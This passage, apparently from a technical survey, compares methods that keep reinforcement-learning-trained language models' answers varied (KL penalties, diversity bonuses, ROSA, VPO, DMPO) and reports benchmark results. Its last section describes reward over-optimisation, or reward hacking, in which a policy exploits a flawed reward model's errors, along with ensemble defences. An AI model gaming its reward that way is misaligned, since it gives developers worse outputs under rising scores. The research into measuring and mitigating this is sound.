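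MARA also spreads probability over texts, but developers usually want variety in ideas. If one proof can be worded in a thousand ways and another in ten, a policy that gives all good texts equal probability produces the first proof a hundred times as often. ROSA avoids this when each kind of proof has its own reward function, but this requires someone to define the kinds.

### Other divergences

The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it penalises the policy heavily for dropping responses that the reference model often gives. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", which suggests that switching from reverse to forward KL should preserve diversity.

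GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show that it's more complicated. With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards give equal denominators, so 9 to 1 stays 9 to 1 here too.

Forward KL leaves more probability than reverse KL on responses that are only slightly worse than the best one. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.01. The worse response keeps 5% under forward KL and 0.005% under reverse KL. But forward KL also leaves more probability on wrong answers. With the 45%, 5% and 50% reference model and β = 0.1, the wrong answer C keeps 5% under forward KL and less than 0.01% under reverse KL.

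Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found a way to avoid this. They first let the original model try each training problem eight times. On problems it nearly always solves, they train the new model to stay close to the original's correct answers, using either forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related but symmetrical measure. On all other problems, they use reinforcement learning with no penalty. The forward KL part amounts to imitating stored answers, so they describe it as rehearsal.

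They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries on one benchmark, Bird, and also tested it on another, Spider:

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL, solved problems | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |
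| Jensen-Shannon, solved problems | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon, all problems | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL did about equally well. The advantage of rehearsal appeared on the unfamiliar benchmark and was larger still when the same models attempted mathematics problems. The average mathematics score was 60.4% for the original model, 61.0% after training with forward KL and 48.5% after training with reverse KL. The advantage looks more like protection against forgetting than a fix for ties. Only rehearsal on all the problems beat the original model's pass@16 on Bird, and it had the lowest accuracy of the trained models when only one answer counted.

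*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off across this line of work, where weakening or replacing the KL penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1.

### Diversity bonuses

A diversity bonus rewards differences between the responses in a set, so the developer needs a function that measures how different two responses are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Tianjian Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each response's reward by its average distance from the others. The distance can come from a classifier that judges whether two responses mean the same thing. GX-Chen and colleagues criticise the method but acknowledge that it preserves diversity and significantly improves performance.

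If the distance is 1 for different actions and 0 for identical ones, the expected score is

Σ π(y) · R(y) · (1 − π(y)).

In the three-action example, this score is highest at 50% A, 50% B and no C, as in ROSA. But if only one answer is right and the policy gives it with probability a, the score is a · (1 − a), which is highest when the policy is wrong half the time.

For rewards of 0 and 1, GX-Chen and colleagues show that this bonus belongs to the ROSA family but uses an unsuitable rule for scoring a set of responses. If k of n responses satisfy a reward function, the set scores k · (n − k)/(n − 1). With eight responses, the score is 1 for one success, 2.3 for four and 0 for eight. Their theorem about the even spread doesn't cover this bonus because the score falls as the number of successes rises past half of n.

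They also object that ordinary policy gradient is biased here, because it treats each response's distance from the others as fixed, although the distances change with the policy. In these examples the bias helps. With one right answer, the true gradient contains the factor 1 − 2a, which turns negative once a passes one half. The biased update contains 1 − a instead, so on average it keeps raising a until it reaches 1. With two right answers, the biased update's stable end point is still the even split. The algorithm used in practice may therefore work better than one that follows the objective's true gradient.

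The frequency correction of Sinha and colleagues similarly gives less reward for common outcomes, and it needs a rule for deciding which outcomes are the same.

Other methods reward the set of responses as a whole. Hamid et al. and Orney et al. multiply the set's average reward by a measure of its diversity, such as the number of distinct clusters of responses. A wrong answer can then raise the score of the right answers drawn with it. With sets of four in the three-action example, the best policy chooses C about 7% of the time if the measure is the number of distinct actions, and about 9% if it is the average distance.

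The bonus can also be added to the reward instead of multiplying it, so that each response earns its reward plus a weight times the share of other responses that differ from it. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this weight needs extensive tuning. With rewards of 0 and 1, the problem is milder than they suggest, at least at the optimum. The best policy splits evenly between A and B and never gives C at any weight up to 1, but it gives C 17% of the time at a weight of 2. If a problem has only one right answer, the best policy always gives that answer at any weight up to one half. The choice of weight matters more with graded rewards. If B is worth 0.9, the best policy always gives A at a weight of 0.05, but gives A only 55% of the time at a weight of 0.5.

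A bonus of any kind helps little when users want opposite things. In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues with two exactly opposed reward functions, a policy trained with the multiplied bonus learned nothing, because the average reward was zero and multiplying it by a distance still gave zero.

### Which objectives rank policies correctly

GX-Chen and colleagues object to entropy and diversity bonuses mainly because these bonuses can rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. ROSA can do this too, as an earlier example showed. The table compares three policies under each objective, using sets of four where an objective applies to sets. Scores are comparable only within a row.

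| Objective | Always A | 25% A, 25% B, 50% C | 50% A, 50% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Entropy bonus, temperature 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Reward times distance, per response | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Reward times average distance, per set | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Added bonus, weight 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
| ROSA with the maximum | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ROSA with the softmax rule | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

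Under ROSA with the maximum, a policy that is wrong half the time scores higher than one that is always right. The softmax rule ranks these two policies correctly, but it still gives a policy that picks all three actions equally often a score of 0.505, just above the score for always giving A.

ROSA's score with the maximum depends only on the probabilities of the right answers, so moving probability from a wrong answer to a right one always raises it. With the multiplied bonuses, the same move can lower the score. GX-Chen and colleagues criticise these bonuses using the example of a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time. The per-response bonus scores this policy at 0.25, above the 0 for always giving A. ROSA scores it at 0.47, below the 0.50 for always giving A. ROSA can accept errors in exchange for covering another right answer, but it never rewards the errors themselves.

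Whether that trade-off is a fault depends on how many responses each user sees. If half of the users want A and half want B, the policy that is wrong half the time satisfies 68% of users who see four responses, but only 25% of those who see one. Always giving A satisfies 50% of users in both cases.

### Matching a target distribution

Another group of methods specifies the distribution the policy should have and trains towards it. In FlowRL, by Zhu and colleagues, a response's target probability is proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. FlowRL has to learn the constant that makes these probabilities add up to one. When the target depends only on the reward, it is the same as the optimum of entropy regularisation and is equally sensitive to the temperature.

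Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL may settle on one part of its target distribution because it still minimises reverse KL. The concern is fair for a limited model or a short training run. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show in small simulations that a flexible model that reaches the optimum matches the target under either forward or reverse KL.

Li, Li and colleagues propose an alternative, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which works within each group of sampled responses. DMPO converts the group's rewards into target shares and computes the model's own shares from the average log-probability per token. It then adds the squared differences between the two sets of shares to GRPO's loss. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.5, each correct response has a target share of 32% and the incorrect one has 4%.

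Averaging over tokens stops long responses from looking extremely unlikely just because of their length, but it also means that DMPO no longer balances the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose two correct responses have 100 and 200 tokens, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. DMPO treats them as perfectly balanced, although the model produces the shorter one about 38,000 times as often. So the paper's claim that a perfect match makes a response's probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward doesn't hold in general for responses of more than one token.

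DMPO nevertheless improved on GRPO in practice. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1% on a measure of how close their solutions come to those of a good conventional solver. On versions with pictures, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. DMPO's mathematics scores were 2.0% higher. These scores measure solution quality, so they are only indirect evidence of variety.

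### What the developer has to supply

The methods differ most in the information that they need.

| Method | Input besides the reward | Two equally good answers | Wrong answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Temperature | Even split | Always some |
| KL penalty | Reference model, penalty weight | Reference model's ratio | Some, if the reference model gives them |
| MARA | The same, plus a threshold | Even split | Some, if the reference model gives them |
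| Multiplied diversity bonus | Distance measure | Even split | Depends on the version and the problem |
| DMPO | Temperature, weight of the extra term | Equal probability per token | Some |
| ROSA with the maximum | Distribution over reward functions | Even split, if each has its own equally likely function | None, with one-hot rewards |

A temperature is the easiest to supply, but it doesn't specify which differences between responses matter. A KL penalty gets some of this information from the reference model, along with that model's biases toward particular responses. MARA removes these biases among good responses and needs only one more number, so it probably takes the least effort to try for a developer who already has a reference model and a clear threshold.

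A distance measure and a distribution over reward functions can contain much the same information. For example, a classifier that sorts answers into kinds can serve as a distance measure or define one reward function per kind. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches require more than the original reward.

Each can also express things the other can't. A distance measure works for stories or molecules whose kinds nobody could list in advance, because it only has to compare the responses it is given. But it can't represent that 60% of users want one answer and 40% want another, or that a judge is right three times out of four. Those cases require probabilities over what counts as good, which a distribution over reward functions supplies directly.

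## Experiments in language model fine-tuning

In experiments, ROSA and VPO both make small language models give more varied answers, which helps when someone can pick the best of many attempts. When only one attempt counts, VPO often does worse than ordinary training. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from having several reward functions, because scoring attempts together under a single reward function produces a good part of the gain.

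### Two exactly opposed rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on a mathematics test with unreliable judges and on two language tasks designed to require varied outputs. In the simpler language task, a tiny transformer (the kind of neural network used in language models) takes a prompt of three integers and generates five more. One reward function gives 1 if all five have the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 if they are mixed. The other gives the negative of that reward.

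Since the two cancel out, ordinary policy gradient learned nothing, with or without a multiplicative diversity bonus. After 2,048 training steps, its pass@k curve was identical to the untrained model's.

ROSA scored 16 answers together and did learn. A model that picks integers at random writes five matching ones in 1 of 32 tries, and five opposite ones equally often, so a set of 16 contains about one such answer on average. Suppose it is a matching answer and the other 15 are mixed. Under the reward function that favours matching, it raises the best score in the set from 0 to 1. Under the other function it scores −1, but the best score stays at 0 because of the mixed answers. Its credit, averaged over the two functions, is therefore 0.5.

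The same rule keeps the policy from converging on matching answers. If 15 of 16 answers match and the other is their opposite, that one answer raises the best score under the reward function that favours it from −1 to 1. It gets an average credit of 1, and the matching answers get none.

The trained policy gave each kind of answer about half the time. Its success rate under either reward function was therefore about 50% with one draw and rose with more draws. With an exactly even split, five draws would include the wanted kind 97% of the time.

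The rewards cancel by design, so this experiment demonstrates the mechanism more than it tests which method is better. A single answer from the ROSA policy still has an average reward of zero, so the benefit appears only when a user sees several answers.

### Correct answers of four lengths

The mathematics task is closer to real fine-tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They used the four reward functions described earlier, each of which accepts only correct answers within its own length range. Training took 10,000 steps, with 16 problems per step and eight responses per problem.

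Ordinary policy gradient training used the average of the four reward functions, which gives the same reward for a correct answer in any of the length ranges. Most of the resulting model's answers were 400 to 1,600 characters long. The ROSA models, trained with either the maximum or the softmax rule, produced correct answers in all four ranges. Despite this variety, their overall pass@k on 500 test problems matched that of ordinary training.

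This fits the theory, which predicts no loss when the reward functions are equally likely and the model can satisfy each of them. A 2-billion-parameter model can evidently write both short and long solutions to the problems it can solve.

However, the variety is rather shallow. GX-Chen and colleagues print two answers that a ROSA model gave when asked to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i. The short one has 196 characters and reaches 6 + 9i in two steps. The long one has 4,245 characters. It starts with the same two steps, then repeats the calculation several times, adding general remarks about the uses of complex numbers and phrases like "Let's break it down". The researchers wanted long answers because these can be more instructive, but the reward functions check only correctness and length, and padding a correct answer is the easiest way to satisfy both. A developer who wants explanations would need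 a reward function that detects them.

### How Vector Policy Optimization works

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues provide most of the evidence on standard benchmarks. Their method, VPO, has the same objective as ROSA with the maximum, but the model writes its attempts one after another in a single response. One update for one prompt works as follows.

1. The prompt asks for three different answers, each inside its own numbered tags. The model writes eight such responses, so there are 24 answers in total.
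2. The program scores each answer on every component of the reward and keeps the scores as a list, or vector. For a program, the components can be the individual tests it has to pass.
3. It draws 100 random weightings of the components. All eight responses share these weightings, so their scores are comparable.
4. Under each weighting, it takes the best of a response's three answers. The average of these best scores over the 100 weightings is the reward for the whole response.
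5. GRPO compares the eight rewards and makes every token of the better responses more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely.

Suppose a maze has two kinds of treasure. One route collects all the gold and scores (1, 0), another collects all the diamonds and scores (0, 1), and a compromise scores (0.6, 0.6). Averaged over all weightings, the best scores are:

| Answers in the response | VPO's reward |
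|---|---|
| The gold route only | 0.50 |
| The compromise only | 0.60 |
| The gold route and the compromise | 0.68 |
| The gold route and the diamond route | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.76 |

Repeating an answer adds nothing, while a different answer adds the most where the existing ones are weak.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an answer supported if it is the single best one under some weighting, treating answers with identical scores as one. If a response has room for all the supported answers, the best response contains every one, so it includes a best answer for any weighting a user might later choose. If there isn't enough room, the answers in the best response are still all different.

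In the second case, the guarantee about later choices no longer holds. If a response can contain only two answers, the best response in the example contains the gold and diamond routes. But a user who weights the treasures equally would prefer the compromise, which is worth 0.6 to them, compared with 0.5 for each of the other routes. The experiments used three answers and rewards with four or more components, so this could happen in practice.

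The number of random weightings matters little as long as it is more than one. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues retrained a model with different numbers of weightings, the best score among 30 answers was 0.688 with one weighting, 0.864 with four, 0.862 with 16 and 0.860 with 100. Extra weightings add almost no computation because the program scores each answer only once.

### Writing answers in sequence or drawing them separately

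A VPO model generates each answer with its earlier ones in context, so unlike a ROSA policy, it doesn't need randomness to vary its answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this approach requires the developer to change the prompt and the model to follow a strict format, and that large sets of answers require very long responses. They also note that researchers disagree about whether current language models give more varied answers in sequence than in separate draws.

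Requiring several answers per response can seriously hinder a model at the start of training. On the maze task described below, an untrained model's best score over 30 routes was 0.714 when it wrote one route per response, but only 0.334 when it had to write three.

Another drawback is that VPO assigns a single credit to the whole response. If a response contains two good answers and a useless one, all three become more likely, and training can correct this only by comparing many responses. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest extending VPO to credit each answer separately, which would bring it closer to ROSA.

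### Results on four tasks

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained models from the Qwen3 family on four tasks:

- MuSiQue asks questions that require combining facts from two to four of 20 paragraphs. The components are up to four correct citations and the accuracy of the final answer. The model had 1.7 billion parameters.
- Maze asks for a route through a 9 × 9 grid, with components for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. The gold and the diamonds are near opposite corners, and no route within the step limit can visit both corners. The model had 4 billion parameters.
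- EUREQA describes a chain of linked people, places and works, and the model has to name five of them, with one component for each. The model had 8 billion parameters.
- ToolRL asks the model to call software tools correctly. The components are the format, the choice of tool, and the names and values of the tool's inputs. The model had 1.7 billion parameters.

Each task also has one fixed weighting, used to train with GRPO and to test all methods. It counts the components equally, except on MuSiQue, where the final answer counts three times as much as a citation.

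There were five main rivals. One was GRPO with the fixed weighting, and another was GRPO with a random weighting for each training example. Max@k training scores separately drawn answers by the best of four. MaxRL is another method that uses a single fixed reward. Multi-RLVR has the model write three answers per response, like VPO, but adds up their scores under the fixed weighting. The table gives best@30, the highest score among 30 answers:

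| Training | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| GRPO, random weightings | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Max@k | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| MaxRL | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO beats GRPO on every task, even though GRPO was trained on the same weighting used in the test. VPO also beats max@k training on three tasks but is slightly behind it on ToolRL.

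With only three answers, VPO doesn't lead on any of the four tasks. Max@k training scores 0.757 on MuSiQue, against 0.742 for VPO, and also leads on Maze and ToolRL. On EUREQA, GRPO with random weightings is ahead by 0.003. This comparison is somewhat unfair to VPO because picking three answers at random from ten responses breaks up the sets that the model wrote together. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues kept the sets whole, VPO led on Maze with two or more answers. On ToolRL, it stayed within 0.011 of max@k training with three or more.

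They trained each method only once per task for this table, so some of the differences could be due to luck. Their additional experiments on MuSiQue give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. With the same test settings, GRPO's best@30 was 0.728 in one run and 0.767 in another, while VPO's was 0.832, 0.847 and 0.860 in three runs. VPO's advantage over GRPO on this task is therefore probably not due to luck. Its advantage over max@k training, 0.030 in the table, is smaller than the difference between the two GRPO runs.

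### More variety than a higher temperature gives

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, can also make a GRPO model's answers more varied. On MuSiQue, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased GRPO's best@30 from 0.767 to 0.788, still below VPO's worst result of 0.847.

Raising the temperature helped GRPO more on EUREQA. Its score rose from 0.251 to 0.273, while VPO's stayed at about 0.285, so the gap shrank from 0.034 to 0.014. The standard deviation of VPO's score at the highest temperature was 0.018, so the remaining gap may not be real.

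Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also counted how many different answers the models gave on MuSiQue. Two answers count as different if they score differently on at least one component, and an answer counts as competent if it gets at least half the maximum score.

| Per 30 answers | Untrained | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Different and competent answers | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |

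GRPO removes most of the untrained model's variety, good and bad. VPO keeps most of it and makes much more of it useful. Variety alone does not guarantee a high best@30. On the same task, Multi-RLVR's answers differed more in their component scores than VPO's did, but its best@30 of 0.633 was the lowest of the trained models.

### Which part of the method helps

VPO differs from GRPO in three ways. It scores answers as a set, it uses random weightings, and it writes the answers in sequence.

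Random weightings alone do not increase variety. With one answer per response, GRPO scored 0.728 on MuSiQue with or without them, as the theory predicts for a single attempt.

Scoring answers as a set helps even with a fixed weighting. Max@k training raised the MuSiQue score from 0.728 to 0.802, which is about 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO. It achieved 90% of VPO's gain on Maze but almost none of it on EUREQA.

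The rest of the gain could come from random weightings, from writing answers in sequence, or from both. Multi-RLVR doesn't settle which, because it adds up the answers' scores instead of taking the maximum, so its model gains as much from a third good answer as from the first. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues conclude from its poor results that writing several answers isn't enough without random weightings, but scoring by the sum could also explain those results. A cleaner test would train a model to write three answers and score it by the best of them under the fixed weighting. It would also be useful to test ROSA with random weightings and separately drawn answers.

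They did check whether VPO wins only because it scores more answers during training. GRPO with eight responses per prompt scores eight answers, while VPO scores 24. On MuSiQue, they therefore gave GRPO 24 responses, which also tripled the number of responses it had to generate. These were new runs, tested with three answers:

| Training | Responses per prompt | best@3 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 0.741 |
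| GRPO | 24 | 0.763 |
| GRPO, random weightings | 24 | 0.755 |
| GDPO | 24 | 0.765 |
| VPO | 8 | 0.779 |

GDPO is a version of GRPO that rescales each reward component separately, so that one highly variable component can't dominate. Neither the additional responses nor the rescaling eliminated the gap, although the remaining difference of 0.014 is small for a comparison of single runs. Max@k training, the strongest competing method on this task, was run without the additional responses.

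Another approach is to tell the model which weighting to aim for and vary the weighting to get different answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this on Maze and got 0.205 with three answers, whether they gave the model the test's weighting or random ones. The model had learned to ignore the weighting and repeat one route. The score is less than half that of plain GRPO, so the run probably went wrong in some more basic way and is weak evidence about the approach in general.

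### Variety when one answer is perfect

It's somewhat surprising that VPO helps on MuSiQue, EUREQA and ToolRL. Maze is built so that no route is best on every component of the reward, but on the other three tasks a perfect answer gets full marks on every component and is therefore best under every weighting. The proposition about supported answers implies that a response containing one perfect answer can't be improved, so the objective doesn't reward a perfect model for varying its answers.

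The 8-billion-parameter model scored below 0.3 on EUREQA even with 30 answers. A model that doesn't know the right answer does better making three different guesses than repeating one guess three times. This is also true under a fixed weighting, which is presumably why max@k training improves on GRPO.

Random weightings add a reward for partial success. Suppose one answer names only the first person in a chain correctly and another names only the second. Under a fixed weighting that counts the two components equally, each answer scores 0.5, and so does the pair. The pair scores 0.75 when averaged over random weightings. VPO therefore rewards keeping both answers, while best-of-n training with a fixed weighting gives the pair no advantage over either answer alone.

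This fits the argument of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues that ordinary training drops promising answers too early. The argument is plausible, but it is about what happens during training, and the proposition covers only the optimum.

### Programming and evolutionary search

Programming suits VPO because each test a program must pass can be a component of the reward. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, on about 24,000 problems, once with GRPO and once with VPO. They tested both models on 279 newer programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

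GRPO solved more problems than VPO when only one program counted, but VPO overtook it as the number of programs grew. On average, VPO's best program passed a larger share of tests than GRPO's at every number of programs, and this lead widened as the number grew.

They then used both models in OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolutionary search. OpenEvolve repeatedly asks a model for new programs, runs them, and shows the model earlier attempts with their scores. Each search ran for 200 rounds with three programs per round. The problems were 32 of the hardest in the collection, and neither model had fully solved any of them in a selection round with 30 attempts each. The search with the GRPO model soon stopped making progress, while the VPO model kept finding new solutions, including some to problems that neither model had solved by plain sampling.

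Before any search, the best of 30 programs for each of these 32 problems passed 44% of the tests on average for VPO and 26% for GRPO. Evolutionary search builds on partly working programs, so this head start is a real benefit of VPO, but it means that the difference in search results doesn't come only from variety during the search. The researchers chose 50 problems and reported the 32 for which both searches finished.

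### What a single answer loses

VPO often improves results with many answers but worsens them with only one. In the MuSiQue runs that compared temperatures, GRPO scored 0.735 on average with one answer, and VPO scored 0.663. With 30 answers, GRPO scored 0.767 and VPO scored 0.847. On Maze, GRPO and max@k training did better than VPO with one answer, but VPO did better than both with two or more.

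Part of this loss comes from the method itself. A VPO model writes three answers that are supposed to differ, and usually at most one of them is the best under the test's weighting, so a user who gets one at random will often get a worse one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept this and recommend VPO only for systems that search among answers.

Experiments with a single reward function show a milder version of the same pattern. In mathematics tests by Takashiro and colleagues, GRPO was competitive when the model had very few attempts, but training for the best of two attempts did better with moderate and large numbers of attempts, up to 256. Training on pairs was therefore enough to help with much larger sets. These results support scoring attempts together, but they don't test reward uncertainty.

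The answer-length experiment is the exception, since ROSA matched ordinary training there even when only one answer counted. All four kinds of answer were equally correct, so choosing between them at random did not hurt performance. On MuSiQue, the different answers usually aren't equally good.

In practice, the choice between VPO and GRPO therefore depends mainly on how many answers a system can check. On MuSiQue, VPO does better with as few as three. On ToolRL, GRPO still leads with three answers, by 0.921 to 0.897, and VPO leads with five. These results give no reason to use VPO for a chatbot that shows its first answer without checking alternatives.

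### Where the extra variety didn't help

On Maze, the untrained model beat every trained one. Its best@30 was 0.714, compared with 0.593 for VPO and 0.432 for GRPO. A route that reaches the exit safely scores 0.5 if it collects nothing and 0.75 if it collects all the gold, so the untrained model's best route often scored close to 0.75.

Training still helped when the model had few attempts. With three routes, the untrained model scored 0.341 and VPO 0.512. The untrained model caught up at about ten routes and kept improving with more, while VPO's score hardly rose between ten routes and 30. VPO seems to have learned a few fairly reliable routes per maze and stopped finding some better ones. GRPO scored 0.432 for any number of routes from three to 30, so it almost always repeated one route, which on average was worse than a safe route that collects nothing.

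A developer who can check 30 routes per maze would therefore do best with the untrained model. The mazes are an exception, because on the other three tasks the untrained models were far behind even with 30 answers.

VPO also needs reward components that disagree. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, with five ratings from a reward model, including helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 across the VPO model's answers, so changing their weights hardly changed which answer was best.

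| Training | 1 answer | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.776 |

VPO gained the most from additional answers, but only because it started lower. With one answer it was no better than the untrained model, and it never overtook GRPO.

VPO can have an advantage even when the correlation is high. On ToolRL, the components had a correlation of 0.86 across VPO's answers, but VPO still beat GRPO by 0.027 when 16 answers counted. Both correlations were measured after training, so they don't show whether a developer could tell beforehand that VPO won't help.

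Nearly identical ratings are probably common in chat, where one reward model often produces all of them. In that case, choosing components that measure different things may matter more than choosing the training method.

### The same objective in image generation

Onoda and colleagues' work on images is the closest later use of the objective outside language. Their method generates images separately and credits each one only for the kinds it improves, as ROSA does, so it avoids VPO's strict format and shared credit.

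Their fairness experiment is better replicated than the language model results, with three training runs per method. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with one reward function for each of five categories of perceived race, and generated 16 portraits for each of 200 occupations. Their fairness score is 1 when the categories are equally common across all the portraits. Measured with a classifier that they didn't use in training, the score was 0.494 for the original model, 0.521 after training that scored each picture alone, and 0.771 after training on sets of five. The training didn't lower image quality or the match between pictures and prompts.

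The result was much weaker within each batch of 16 portraits. All five categories appeared in 9% of the original model's batches and 19% of the trained model's. A generator that gave each category a 20% chance for every occupation would include all five in 86% of batches. Much of the improved balance must therefore come from the trained model favouring different categories for different occupations, although the objective rewards variety within each prompt.

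Onoda and colleagues state a limit that also applies to ROSA and VPO. Training can only reinforce kinds of output that the model already produces at least occasionally. If a kind never appears in the samples, no response can earn credit for it, whatever reward functions the developer supplies.

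## Protection against a wrong reward and its limits

In most of those experiments, every reward function was correct, and the uncertainty was about which good answer someone wanted. GX-Chen and colleagues also recommend ROSA for cases where the reward itself may be wrong. In those cases, spreading the attempts over several candidate reward functions (hedging) helps if a reliable check follows, even when most of the candidates are wrong. But hedging can backfire when one candidate gives a bad answer a high score, because ROSA treats that score as a preference to satisfy.

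### Over-optimisation

Training against a reward model learned from human comparisons favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels and optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which they called the gold score, first rose and then fell.

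When they simply picked the response with the highest proxy score among N candidates, the gain in gold score followed the formula

d · (u − v · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and u and v are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = u/(2v) and is gone at twice that distance. They settled on this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted d · (u − v · log d), with different constants. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores.

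For the gold score to fall, the proxy score needs errors other than ordinary noise, such as ones that grow as the responses become stranger. If the proxy score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both followed a bell curve with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true quality on average. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a policy that moves away from the reward model's training data soon forces that model to extrapolate.

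A weak KL penalty magnifies these errors because the optimal policy responds exponentially to differences in reward. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly rated one by 148. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 22,000. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, say the resulting loss of true reward grows exponentially, but this growth has a limit because the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward.

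A stronger penalty reduces the damage mainly by limiting optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the original model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting more comparisons improves a proxy reward model only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact law is uncertain, but growth in proportion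 to the data, or to its square root, fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted stored responses and did not train a policy, so the results are evidence about reward models more than about any training algorithm.

### Pessimism

Because a single reward model may be wrong, a developer can train several and compare them. For each task and model size, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed more once training had changed the policy's responses, so disagreement can serve as a warning that the reward may be wrong.

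Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores of such an ensemble into one reward:

- the average of the scores
- the minimum, which counts only the harshest score
- the average minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the reward when the models disagree.

Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores is pessimistic, and so is penalising a response when the scores vary. Plain averaging isn't, because one model that overrates a response by enough can still give it the highest average.

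Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic rule over-optimised, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

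Eisenstein and colleagues used mostly human preference data and got less encouraging results. The rule for combining the reward models' scores made little difference, though averaging was usually at or near the top and taking the minimum was generally the worst. How the reward models had been trained mattered more. In a Reddit summarisation task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original model 85.3% of the time. Using five reward models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and the models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining.

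### Hedging across the ensemble

Pessimism favours a single answer that every reward model scores reasonably well. ROSA keeps the scores separate and favours a set of attempts that contains a high-scoring answer for each model.

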